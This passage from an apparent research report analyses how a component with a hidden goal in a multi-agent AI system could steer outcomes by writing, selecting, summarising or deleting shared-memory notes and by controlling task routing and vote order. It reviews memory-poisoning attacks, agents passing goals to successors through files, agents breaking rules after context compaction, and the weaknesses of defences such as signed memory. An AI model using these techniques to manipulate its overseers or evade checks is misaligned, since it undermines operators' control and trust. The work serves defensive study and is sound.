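The figure of 0.51 above assumed that a note stays effective over time. Das and colleagues tested this by inserting up to 100 unrelated sessions between writer and successor, for ten combinations of model and scenario. The memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of the eight the note was about as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. Two of the notes triggered the action nearly every time despite about 58 kilobytes of later entries.

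The other three notes lost their effect, and they concerned the most harmful actions in the test. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the eleventh session added a warning that the earlier entry was malicious. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first session checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it. GPT-5 Mini never rejected its note, but the note lost its effect as other entries accumulated. Later instances can therefore correct what they inherit, and they have more reason to when a note is harmful. However, the sessions could only add entries, and a store that merges or prunes its notes might have lost more.

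Working contexts lose material faster, because every compaction replaces the history with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules that banned copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth about 2.65, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted about half a rule on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted nearly all three. Performance on the task suffered much less, because the agents could reread their files. Compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens.

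Salle and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the statements about what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a much lower rate in *Lost in Context Compaction*, with only 17% of such constraints surviving on average. Their summarisers were mostly small open models, and each constraint typically appeared once, at the top of a 100,000-token context, which probably accounts for much of the gap. They also had an agent on the open model gpt-oss-120b review an inbox under the instruction to delete nothing without approval. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. When the next user message restated the instruction, it deleted emails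 in 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effects of a summary's length and content. Agents never crossed the stated limits when the summary preserved them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out.

Some of this forgetting protects against a component with its own goal, since a coder whose summary omits the reviewer's objections has to learn them again. But forgetting could also increase the component's leverage, because summaries tend to keep what the work needs and drop what restrains it. A private goal that reads like part of the job ("use this package for dates") would probably survive, while the rule against touching the payments folder would be more likely to be dropped. Nobody seems to have tested this with a hidden goal. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it.

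Drift may also become a weaker obstacle as models improve. In *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, every agent strayed from its goal under pressure. A year later, most of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goals unless they inherited another model's context. A component that keeps to its assigned goal for longer could presumably do the same with an unassigned one.

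### Reach, visibility and revocation

The first of the five questions is whether a position can choose outcomes or only block them. Persistence gives a component more chances to do what its role already allows, which can turn blocking into choosing, as with the tester that could reject ten versions in a row. The answers to the other four questions depend on what persists.

| What persists | How many components it reaches | How long it lasts | Who can see it | How to revoke it |
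|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every role that runs on the model | Until the operator changes the model | Nobody directly, though a pattern may appear over many runs | Change the model |
| Running process | Whatever it has permission to call | Until it ends or someone stops it | Anyone who reads its logs | Stop it and withdraw its access |
| Working context | One run, and the readers of its reports | Until a reset, with losses at each summary | Anyone who reads the run's history | Reset it |
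| External record | Every run that loads or finds it | Until someone deletes it | Anyone who opens it | Delete it and its copies |

Few people inspect an external record in practice, though it is often plain text and looks like the easiest of these to check. The developers in the study behind *MemoSync* (2026) rarely read their agents' instruction files in full once the files had grown, and none maintained the memory continuously. Ten checked it only when results went wrong. Twelve could not tell which memory the agent was following as it worked, so an outdated entry could take effect before anyone stopped it.

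Deleting the record, or even the whole memory, doesn't always stop an agent from passing a goal to its successor. Das and colleagues found that having another model audit each note before storage reduced the handover of goals but didn't end it. They also removed the memory tool and all mention of memory, leaving only a file system that persisted between sessions. Agents in session A then wrote the goal to ordinary files, with names such as "handover" or "standing practice", about as often as they had written it to memory. Across the 156 combinations of model and scenario in this comparison, success fell from 71% of runs to 11%, mainly because nothing loaded the file automatically and the successor had to come across it and open it during unrelated work. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped passing goals on, while Gemini 3.6 Flash still did so in all but one of the scenarios where it had succeeded with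 memory.

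## Control of shared memory

A note can affect later work only if some component reads it, so whatever loads, merges or deletes notes also influences what information is available to later runs.

### Six rights over the same notes

"Control of memory" can mean the right to write entries, read them, select which ones a run receives, summarise them, delete them, or record who wrote what. Different components often hold these rights. In the web shop, the orchestrator writes notes, the memory store's search code selects them, and a separate model might merge old ones once a week.

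Suppose the coder proposed an external date package in March, and the reviewer refused it because it broke the refunds page. In June, a similar bug appears. In the table, a component trying to get the package into the code is given one right at a time.

| Right | What the component does | What changes in June |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Adds a note that the shop now uses the package for dates | The orchestrator tells the coder to use it |
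| Reading | Learns from the reviewer's notes that changes under ten lines get only a quick look | If the component is the coder, it splits its change into small pieces |
| Selecting | Returns three true notes about jobs where the package worked | The orchestrator suggests the package |
| Summarising | Shortens "the coder proposed the package and the reviewer refused it" to "the team has looked at the package for dates" | The orchestrator treats the package as an open option |
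| Deleting | Removes the note about the refunds page | The reviewer judges the package as if for the first time |
| Recording who wrote what | Names the shop's owner as the source of the coder's old proposal | The orchestrator treats the proposal as a requirement |

Reading is the weakest of these, because the component needs some other role to use what it learns. The other five change what others read, and selecting, summarising and deleting can do so without adding anything false.

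A component that chooses which stored notes the orchestrator receives can strongly influence it, even if every note is true. Suppose the store holds 40 true notes about the package, 30 reporting trouble and 10 reporting success, and the orchestrator receives three. A random draw would return three favourable notes about 1% of the time. The component can return three favourable notes every time, and someone checking the store for errors would find none.

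*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that formed a memory from a set of past experiences and then faced a decision. In one condition, the clean and manipulated versions kept the same number of experiences from the same pool, but different ones. In another, both versions kept the same experiences, and only the order in which the agent worked them into memory differed. Both changes could push agents into the worse decision, across six models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

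The researchers counted only decisions that an agent got right both with no memory and with the clean memory. The baseline is therefore about zero, so their success rate approximates the leverage over those decisions. However, their own software selected the entries, and it did so when the memory was formed rather than at search time. The experiment shows that a selection of true entries can steer an agent, but not how often a model with a goal of its own would find such a selection.

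Anyone who can write to shared memory can also leave things out. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that later processing can't reliably recover evidence that nobody recorded. A tester that omits a failed test from its note achieves the same result as if it had deleted the entry, but no deletion appears in the logs.

### From one job's record to the next job's context

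An entry goes through five steps between the component that causes it and the component that acts on it. Systems differ in the details, and some skip a step.

1. *Writing.* When a job ends, the scaffold puts together a record of the request, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer.
2. *Extraction.* A language model reads the record and pulls out what seems worth keeping, such as a fact, a preference or a lesson. Some systems store relations between named things instead, and others keep most of the original text.
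3. *Storage.* Another model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The store may also link the entry to older ones or merge it with them.
4. *Similarity search.* When a new task arrives, the software embeds the request in the same way and looks for the entries closest to it.
5. *Reading.* The scaffold places the top few entries in the next component's context window, together with the request.

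The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the June request is (3, 4), a note at (4, 3) about the date file scores 24/25 = 0.96. A note at (0, 5) about month-end reports scores 0.80, and the warning at (5, 0) about the refunds page scores 0.60. A store that returns only the two highest-scoring notes leaves out the warning, although nobody meant to hide it. The score doesn't depend on whether a note is true or who wrote it, so a writer who can guess the wording of future requests can make a note rank highly.

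Once the note is in the context window, the model receives it in the same stream of text as everything else. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe two resulting weaknesses. A model has no structural marker that separates instructions from data, and it can't reliably tell which source a sentence came from. Notes are also more believable than a web page because they arrive as part of what the composite already knows. One of the agent systems they tested, Nous Research's HERMES, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the notes appear among the operator's instructions.

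A note can work like a command even when it is phrased as a statement of fact. For example, "Month-end bugs usually start in the date file" leads the searcher to look in that file first. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which a sufficiently prominent memory even overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs.

### How summaries lose the source

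Extraction and summarising can give a memory entry more authority than its source had. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of histories that differed only in the source of one claim. In one version the user stated the claim directly, while in the other it came only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems.

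In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the unadopted claims were recorded as if the user had said or decided them. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average. Only 26.0% of the claims were kept in memory at all, so about two thirds of those kept had gained authority. The average rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The one combination with no errors had kept none of the claims.

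The researchers also gave models such a memory with its source removed, then a task that depended on it. The models took an action the user had not authorised in 50.3% of cases.

These summarisers were doing their ordinary job, so their errors belong in the baseline. A summariser with its own goal would only have to be selective about which claims it promoted, and the results would look like ordinary errors.

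### What planted entries achieve

Security researchers have mostly studied a different attacker, an outsider who gets a false or hostile entry into the memory. In 2025, Dong and colleagues showed with their MINJA attack that an outsider could do this through ordinary conversation with an agent. The agent wrote the harmful record itself and later retrieved it while helping other users of the same store. Sharma's *SMSR* (2026) puts MINJA's success rate at roughly 76% to 99%. That is much higher than most of the later figures below, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

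In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens between writing to memory and acting on it. They built 155 long sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and ran them with five memory systems. In the main runs, the attacker's only action was to place hostile text once, at the end of one tool result in the first session. Each later session started with a fresh context window, so the text could affect it only through memory.

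They used two measures of reach, both of which leave out the session where the text first appeared. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal occurs in at least one later session. Task-level behavioural reach is the share of all later sessions, pooled across runs, in which the goal occurs. If two runs have ten later sessions each, and the goal occurs in one session of the first run and none of the second, behavioural reach is 50% and task-level behavioural reach is 5%.

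The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results when all tasks in a run were of one kind. "Tuned" means another model had repeatedly rewritten the text to suit that memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved in later sessions | Behavioural reach | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach, tuned | Task-level reach, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 45.70% | 21.02% | 70.97% | 44.01% |
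| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38.71% | 20.38% | 66.67% | 29.76% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 24.73% | 7.76% | 30.11% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 16.67% | 15.30% | 50.54% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14.52% | 7.90% | 39.78% | 21.02% |

Four of the five systems stored the text nearly every time, so the differences mostly arose after storage. Graphiti stored it, but its search returns relations between things rather than the original wording, so the hostile part was often lost. Mem0 was the only system in which extraction removed a large share of the text. Letta's two figures are almost equal, which suggests that the text affected few runs, but affected most of the later tasks in those runs. That would fit Letta's design, which keeps a core block of memory in the context at all times.

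Even when an agent saw the untuned text, it carried out the attacker's goal at most a quarter of the time. The example goal in the paper's introduction is forwarding invoices to an outside address. A clean agent would hardly ever do that, so for goals like this the reach figures are probably close to leverage.

Planted text also multiplied, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system stored a record of the action as a new entry. With tuned text in A-MEM, about half of the sessions that retrieved any of it retrieved both the original and one of these new entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries together can look like an established practice.

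Filling the store with harmless entries limits the attack considerably. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and then mixed the task types, task-level reach was at most 5.32%, and Letta's fell to zero. But behavioural reach was still 45.16% with Memora, meaning the attacker succeeded at least once in nearly half of those runs.

### Eager memories, and entries that wait

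How freely an agent writes and reads its memory makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw, using the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in both. HERMES has a broad policy on what to save and loads its memory automatically. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the agent calls the search tool.

On average across the kinds of attack, planted text reached memory in 66.67% of cases for HERMES and 34.25% for OpenClaw. Once there, it changed a later answer in 64.70% of cases for HERMES and 17.40% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

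Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful on long tasks also make it easier to poison. The evidence that these features make poisoning easier is good, but the two systems tested differ in several ways, so the results don't show how much each feature contributes. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, so the claim that these features make memory useful rests on what designers intend. That claim is plausible, because a memory that rarely saves or loads anything can't help much.

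Some memory entries look harmless when they arrive. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack in 1,227 cases: one openly false entry, several plausible entries that mislead only in combination, and a dormant entry that matters only for a particular kind of task. Without defences, the ten models gave the attacker's answer in 45%, 52% and 77% of cases respectively, and in 62.55% overall. In clean runs, nearly every answer was either correct or unclear, so these rates also approximate leverage. The models were mostly small or from 2025 or earlier.

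The combined entries failed mainly when the search didn't retrieve them together, which happened in 38.59% of cases with write-time defences in place. When the search retrieved all of them, they produced the attacker's answer 83.6% of the time.

Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than entries from users. This is worrying for a composite, because most of what enters its shared memory comes from other components.

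### Components that already have the rights

These experiments are weaker evidence about a component with its own goal than their results make them appear, because their attackers have limited access to memory. Yang and colleagues' attacker controls one tool result. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can change the memory directly, as well as stores that several users share. Gao and colleagues' attacker has no access to the store's internal interface. In the web shop, by contrast, the orchestrator writes to the shared memory after every job as part of its role.

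Two studies are partial exceptions. Das and colleagues' agents used their own memory tool to write notes for their successors, and Sharma tested legitimate users who plant false entries through the normal route. But none of these researchers gave a hostile goal to the component that selects, merges or deletes entries.

Such a component would probably have more leverage than an outsider, because it controls the steps at which planted entries tend to get lost. With Graphiti, agents acted on the untuned text in 23% of the sessions where they saw it, but they saw it in only a third of sessions. If the search code returned it every time and agents responded at the same rate, the text would affect 23% of tasks instead of 8%. The real figure might be lower, since the text would also appear in tasks where it made no sense. A selector could also retrieve Gao and colleagues' scattered entries together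 at any time.

A proper test would keep the model fixed, give one component a hidden goal, let it choose only among true entries, and compare its choices with those of an honest selector. The test could start from Pan and colleagues' pairs of memories.

### Defences and their costs

Checking entries before storage works well against openly false ones. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a check for consistency with existing memories cut the attacker's success rate from 45% to 5% for single false entries, but only to 23% for combined entries and 28% for dormant ones. Accuracy on clean tasks fell only slightly, from 94.40% to 93.71%. Using several defences together lowered the overall success rate to 10.7% at about the same accuracy.

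Filters built to catch hostile instructions do worse, because many bad entries contain no instruction. The best filter in Dash and colleagues' comparison caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording and 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Retraining it on memory attacks didn't raise its overall detection rate.

Recording where each entry came from has the best measured trade-off between preventing unauthorised actions and completing legitimate tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' full pipeline, a model found the message that supported each memory, and the software attached a label showing what that source could authorise. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks went from 39.7% to 40.0%. When summarisers had to keep a claim, simply asking them to also keep its speaker and endorsement cut false promotions from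 55.8% to 9.9%.

The labels are only as reliable as the component that assigns them, though. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the record of who said what, but a component that keeps that record could alter it.

Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) goes further by offering a guarantee. In the first of its two parts, a server signs every legitimate entry with a secret key, and the search ignores entries without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero. Signing does not stop a component that has permission to write to the memory, because the server signs that component's false entries too.

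The second part limits how much a few signed entries can do. The software fetches twenty candidates, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats this five times, a judging model classifies each answer, and the majority verdict wins. If one of the twenty candidates is false, it appears in a given draw with probability 5/20 = 0.25. It has to appear in at least three of the five draws to win the vote, so its chance of success is at most

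10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials with an invented company's policies. Without the defence, a single false entry succeeded about 93% of the time.

This guarantee weakens quickly as false entries accumulate. The same calculation gives a limit of 40% for two false entries and 68% for three. In a smaller store with ten honest entries, Sharma measured 38% with one false entry, 80% with two and 93% with three. Keeping the limit near 10% requires roughly nineteen candidates for every false entry. An orchestrator that writes a note after each job could add three or more false entries in a day.

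The defence also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. A simpler defence did about as well in the same test, where the attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time. It answers each question with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. This gives no guarantee, and it helps little when the right answer is only in memory.

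SMSR also depends on a trustworthy signing server, search component and judge. It limits writers' leverage by relying on the components that run the search and count the votes, so a compromised search component could fill all twenty places itself. Write restrictions also don't cover anything outside the store, such as the message board that agents improvised in July 2026.

### The five questions applied to memory

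Control of shared memory makes it possible to promote particular outcomes as well as block them. Writing, selecting, summarising and relabelling entries can all push later work towards a particular result, and deleting an objection may be enough to let a proposal through.

How widely an entry takes effect depends on who loads the store, and it can affect work well beyond its subject. Yang and colleagues mixed four kinds of task in one sequence and aimed the planted text at one of them. In four of the five memory systems, the text also affected other kinds of task, though less often.

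The influence of entries fades slowly. In those mixed sequences, task-level reach fell in four systems between the first ten sessions and those after the thirtieth, but with Letta it stayed at about 15% throughout.

Of the ways to control shared memory, writing entries and selecting which ones to retrieve differ most in how visible their misuse is. A false note stays in the store, where anyone can read it. To detect biased selection, someone would have to log each search and compare what it returned with what it left out, since each entry would still be true.

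Revoking an entry is easy only while nothing depends on it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. They also describe LinEra, a system that records which sources a summariser could see and makes a summary unreadable once someone deletes any of those sources. When the summariser had read whole sessions at once, deleting 1% of the conversation turns removed 73.0% of the derived memories and cut the score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had read four turns at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8% of the memories and lowered the score by about one point. The damage from deleting a bad note therefore depends largely on how much the summariser read at a time, which the designer set before the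 note was written.

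## Control of task routing

A note in shared memory has no effect until some component gets a task that calls for it. In a composite with an orchestrator, the orchestrator decides which component gets which task. *InconLens* (2026) lists centralised systems, in which one orchestrator directs all the workers, among the most widely used designs. The orchestrator in such a system splits the task, assigns the parts, sets their order and combines the answers. Its decisions at each step can change the result even when every worker is honest and competent.

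### Splitting, choosing and combining

Suppose the web shop's orchestrator is trying to ship a change that adds a third-party date package, and three reviewers must judge it. The shop's rules allow a change to ship only if it is both safe and necessary.

| Reviewer | Is it safe? | Is it necessary? | Should it ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

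If the orchestrator has three reviewers vote on whether to ship the change, they reject it two to one. If it has them vote separately on whether the change is safe and whether it is necessary, both pass two to one and the change ships, even though the reviewers' opinions are the same. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can also arise in courts with several judges.

The choice of worker matters whenever competent workers would judge the same work differently. Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of changes that add a package and another accepts 20%, both for defensible reasons. If an honest orchestrator picks between them at random, 50% of such changes are accepted. If an orchestrator always picks the lenient reviewer, 80% are accepted, so its leverage from assignment alone is 0.30.

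Combining agents' answers gives the orchestrator discretion because there are several sensible ways to settle a disagreement. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a debate system in which five agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and send them to an orchestrator. In one run, three agents named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize and two named the right one. The orchestrator sided with the two because their sources were better. In another run, three agents named the wrong film as the highest-grossing ever, and the other two had become unsure. The orchestrator followed the majority.

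That orchestrator was honest, and most readers would accept both of its reasons. An orchestrator with its own goal could look at the answers before deciding whether to count votes or weigh evidence.

### The order of votes

Suppose three reviewers must choose one of three fixes. Fix A patches one function, B rewrites the date file and C adds the package. The first reviewer ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. The orchestrator holds a vote between two of the fixes, then a vote between the winner and the third.

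| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Two of the three reviewers prefer fix A to fix B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the fix that the orchestrator holds back for the second vote always wins. An honest orchestrator that set the order at random would get C a third of the time. An orchestrator that knows the rankings and wants C can raise that probability from 1/3 to 1, so its leverage is 2/3.

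Such circles are uncommon when there are only three options. If every ranking is equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one, or 1 in 18. In the other cases, one fix beats each of the others, and it wins in any order if the reviewers vote sincerely, choosing whichever of the two fixes they prefer. Averaged over all 216 combinations, the orchestrator's leverage over C is only about 0.04. With four options, the chance that no option beats all the others doubles to 1 in 9. Reviewers that run on the same model probably agree more often than random rankings would, which makes circles rarer.

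Political scientists have found that majority preferences normally run in circles when options differ in several respects at once. The classic result is in McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as showing that whoever sets the agenda can use these circles to reach any outcome by putting proposals in the right order. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended this to outcomes that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

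An example from Ali and colleagues shows how this can happen. Three voters rank four policies Z-W-X-Y, X-Y-Z-W and Y-Z-W-X, and the group starts with Z. Y beats Z, then X beats Y, then W beats X, each by two votes to one. The group ends with W, although all three voters prefer Z to W.

McKelvey's voters don't look ahead. In later work by Shepsle and Weingast, described by Ali and colleagues, voters look ahead and the agenda setter has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. Under those rules, the setter in the example could get X at best. But when Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, the setter got W again. The voters know that rejecting Y in the first of three rounds would lead to X, while accepting it leads to W. A majority prefers W to X, so Y passes.

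Their general result is that, given enough rounds, such a setter gets its favourite policy if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. There also has to be a last round, because the setter has far less power when the group can keep reopening the question forever.

Composites fit these conditions fairly well. A model-driven orchestrator usually picks the next step after seeing the last result, and it often decides when the job is finished. An orchestrator that writes a fixed script can't adapt its steps to the results, but its reviewers may be easier to steer than legislators. A reviewer with a fresh context window sees one comparison and doesn't know what the next one will be, so it can't vote with later rounds in mind.

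Order can also affect language models without any circle. In *LLM Voting* (2024), agents voted on 24 projects, and reversing the list reshuffled the collective ranking of the LLaMA-2 agents. The GPT-4 agents' ranking was steadier under that change, but it shifted noticeably when the projects stayed in their original order and only their numbers were reversed. Each agent gave a convincing rationale, and the shift was visible only in the totals. Both models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

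### One proposal and a bad fallback

An orchestrator can also skip the votes and present a single proposal to accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this for public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters either accept it or get a fallback set by law. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget voters will accept. In Oregon, for example, a school district's fallback depended on what it had spent in 1916.

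In the web shop, suppose the reviewer thinks the ideal fix has 60 lines and dislikes a longer fix as much as one shorter by the same amount. The orchestrator wants the longest fix that will pass, because it can hide the package in the extra lines. If the shop already has a 20-line stopgap, the reviewer will accept up to 100 lines, since 20 and 100 are equally far from 60. If the stopgap has 50 lines, the limit falls to 70. If it has 60 or more, the orchestrator gains nothing from controlling the proposal.

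Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official can't change the fallback. An orchestrator sometimes can, for instance by scheduling the review an hour before the monthly export is due, so that rejecting the fix means sending out a broken file.

### When agenda power disappears

An option that beats every other option head-to-head will win a series of pairwise votes if voters are sincere, but it can lose under other procedures. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) examines one in which the group considers options one at a time and stops at the first it accepts. Under this procedure, the option is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last, because any earlier it needs a majority that prefers it to everything still to come. An orchestrator that shows reviewers one version after another uses much the same procedure. The paper also proves that a computer given the voters' rankings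 can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, if one exists.

Agenda power also disappears if the options differ on only one dimension, such as length, and each reviewer prefers fixes closer to its own ideal. The middle reviewer's ideal then beats every other option in pairwise votes. Ali and colleagues show that in the standard model, the setter almost always has full control when there are three or more dimensions, so it can gain by bundling separate issues. An orchestrator could bundle the bug fix with a speed improvement and a clean-up of old code.

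McKelvey's theorem makes this power look greater than it usually is. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that the power depends on the size of the "yolk", a region near the centre of the voters' preferences. When the yolk is small, it is hard to steer the group's decision, and much easier to move it towards the centre than away. An orchestrator would therefore have little influence over the decision of reviewers that mostly agree.

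An orchestrator's control may also depend on how much the workers can communicate. Levine and Plott studied a vote in their own flying club on which aircraft to keep, and then ran experiments. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that controlling only the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision, within limits the paper could not yet define. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect was clearly established only where committee members could barely talk to each other. Workers that exchange messages only with the orchestrator are similarly restricted, because they cannot talk to each other directly.

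Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that chairs in a laboratory experiment used their control of the agenda to arrange votes in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, partly because the chairs returned favours more often. Workers whose memory ends with the episode can't punish an orchestrator at all for an earlier job.

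### A compromised orchestrator in MADBench

MADBench also compares compromised debaters with a compromised orchestrator, using 100 questions and mostly GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An attack on accuracy counts as successful if the system answers a question correctly in a clean run but incorrectly under attack.

| Compromised component | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five debaters | Send different answers to different agents | 5.66% |
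| Three of five debaters | Each argue for a wrong answer of their own | 11.32% |
| Three of five debaters | All argue for the same wrong answer | 28.30% |
| Orchestrator | Ignores the debaters and returns a wrong answer | 100% |

The debaters' percentages correspond to 3, 6 and 15 tasks in a small sample of 53. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the colluders, so the measure doesn't separate leverage from disruption. The colluding debaters rarely persuaded the honest ones. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage happened when the orchestrator combined the answers. When GPT-6 Astra filled every role, the colluders' success rate fell to 3.28%.

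The orchestrator's 100% is nearly guaranteed by the test's design, since nothing stops the orchestrator from returning any answer. Liu and colleagues describe this test as a baseline for direct control. The compromised orchestrator also caused an unauthorised read or write in every run and raised median token use to 181% of a clean run. It made the writes by calling the tools itself, because only the orchestrator has permission to execute them. It caused the reads and the extra token use by adding instructions to the task text.

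None of these attacks works by changing which agent gets a task or the order of tasks. In MADBench, all five agents get the same task description at the same time, so the orchestrator has no routing choices to make. The results therefore show what a component can do when it combines the answers and executes the actions, but they don't isolate the effect of routing.

To test routing alone, researchers could give an orchestrator a hidden goal and a fixed list of tasks, and let it choose only which agent does each task and when. Ordinary code would count the answers and carry out the actions, and an orchestrator with the same choices but no hidden goal would provide the baseline. No such experiment seems to exist yet.

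### What central routing is good for

Better results would be the best reason to accept these risks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In decentralised teams, every agent debated with every other. Centralised teams had an orchestrator. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

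| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Software fixes | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Centralised teams did best on financial analysis, where separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel. They did badly at planning because the orchestrator split work that belonged together. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralised team used one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

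On the sixth benchmark, which tested command-line work, the centralised teams scored 27.8% and the single agents 34.4%. The centralised teams beat the independent teams on five of the six benchmarks, but beat the decentralised teams on only two of the five in the table. The independent teams were also a weak comparison, because the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

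Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These factors estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification factor also didn't significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other measures of coordination.

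There is a sound reason why a hub might limit errors, which *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets out in a simple model. Suppose n workers each make an error with probability p, the errors are independent, and one surviving error ruins the result. If a hub catches a share d of the errors, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With four workers, each with an error rate of 10%, the result fails 34% of the time without a hub and 19% of the time with a hub that catches half the errors. The paper compares this calculation with the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. But the teams had at most four agents, and by this calculation a team of four can fail at most four times as often as a single agent, so 17.2 must measure something else. The calculation also assumes that workers' errors are independent, which is probably false when the workers run on the same AI model.

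Work from 2026 leaves open whether central routing is better. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) calls the evidence on teams mixed, with benefits on parallel tasks and losses on tightly connected ones. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat several kinds of team with the same thinking-token budget. Most comparisons also don't separate the effect of an orchestrator from the effect of more workers. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) separates them by including an orchestrator with only one worker.

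Much also depends on which model is the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% on a measure of structural similarity but completed only 30% of the tasks, and most models couldn't keep delegating coherently over many steps. An orchestrator can therefore cause a lot of disruption without a goal of its own.

The case for central routing is strong for work that divides naturally and weak for other work. Central routing protects against errors by having a hub check and combine answers, but this also gives the hub the power to discard correct answers.

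### Taking powers away from the orchestrator

A fixed-code router, such as Symphony's scheduler, has no goal of its own, and workers can't persuade it. But it can't work out how to split an unfamiliar problem, and it often routes by labels that a model assigned. The leverage then belongs to whichever component assigns the labels, such as the agents that scored the bug backlog described earlier.

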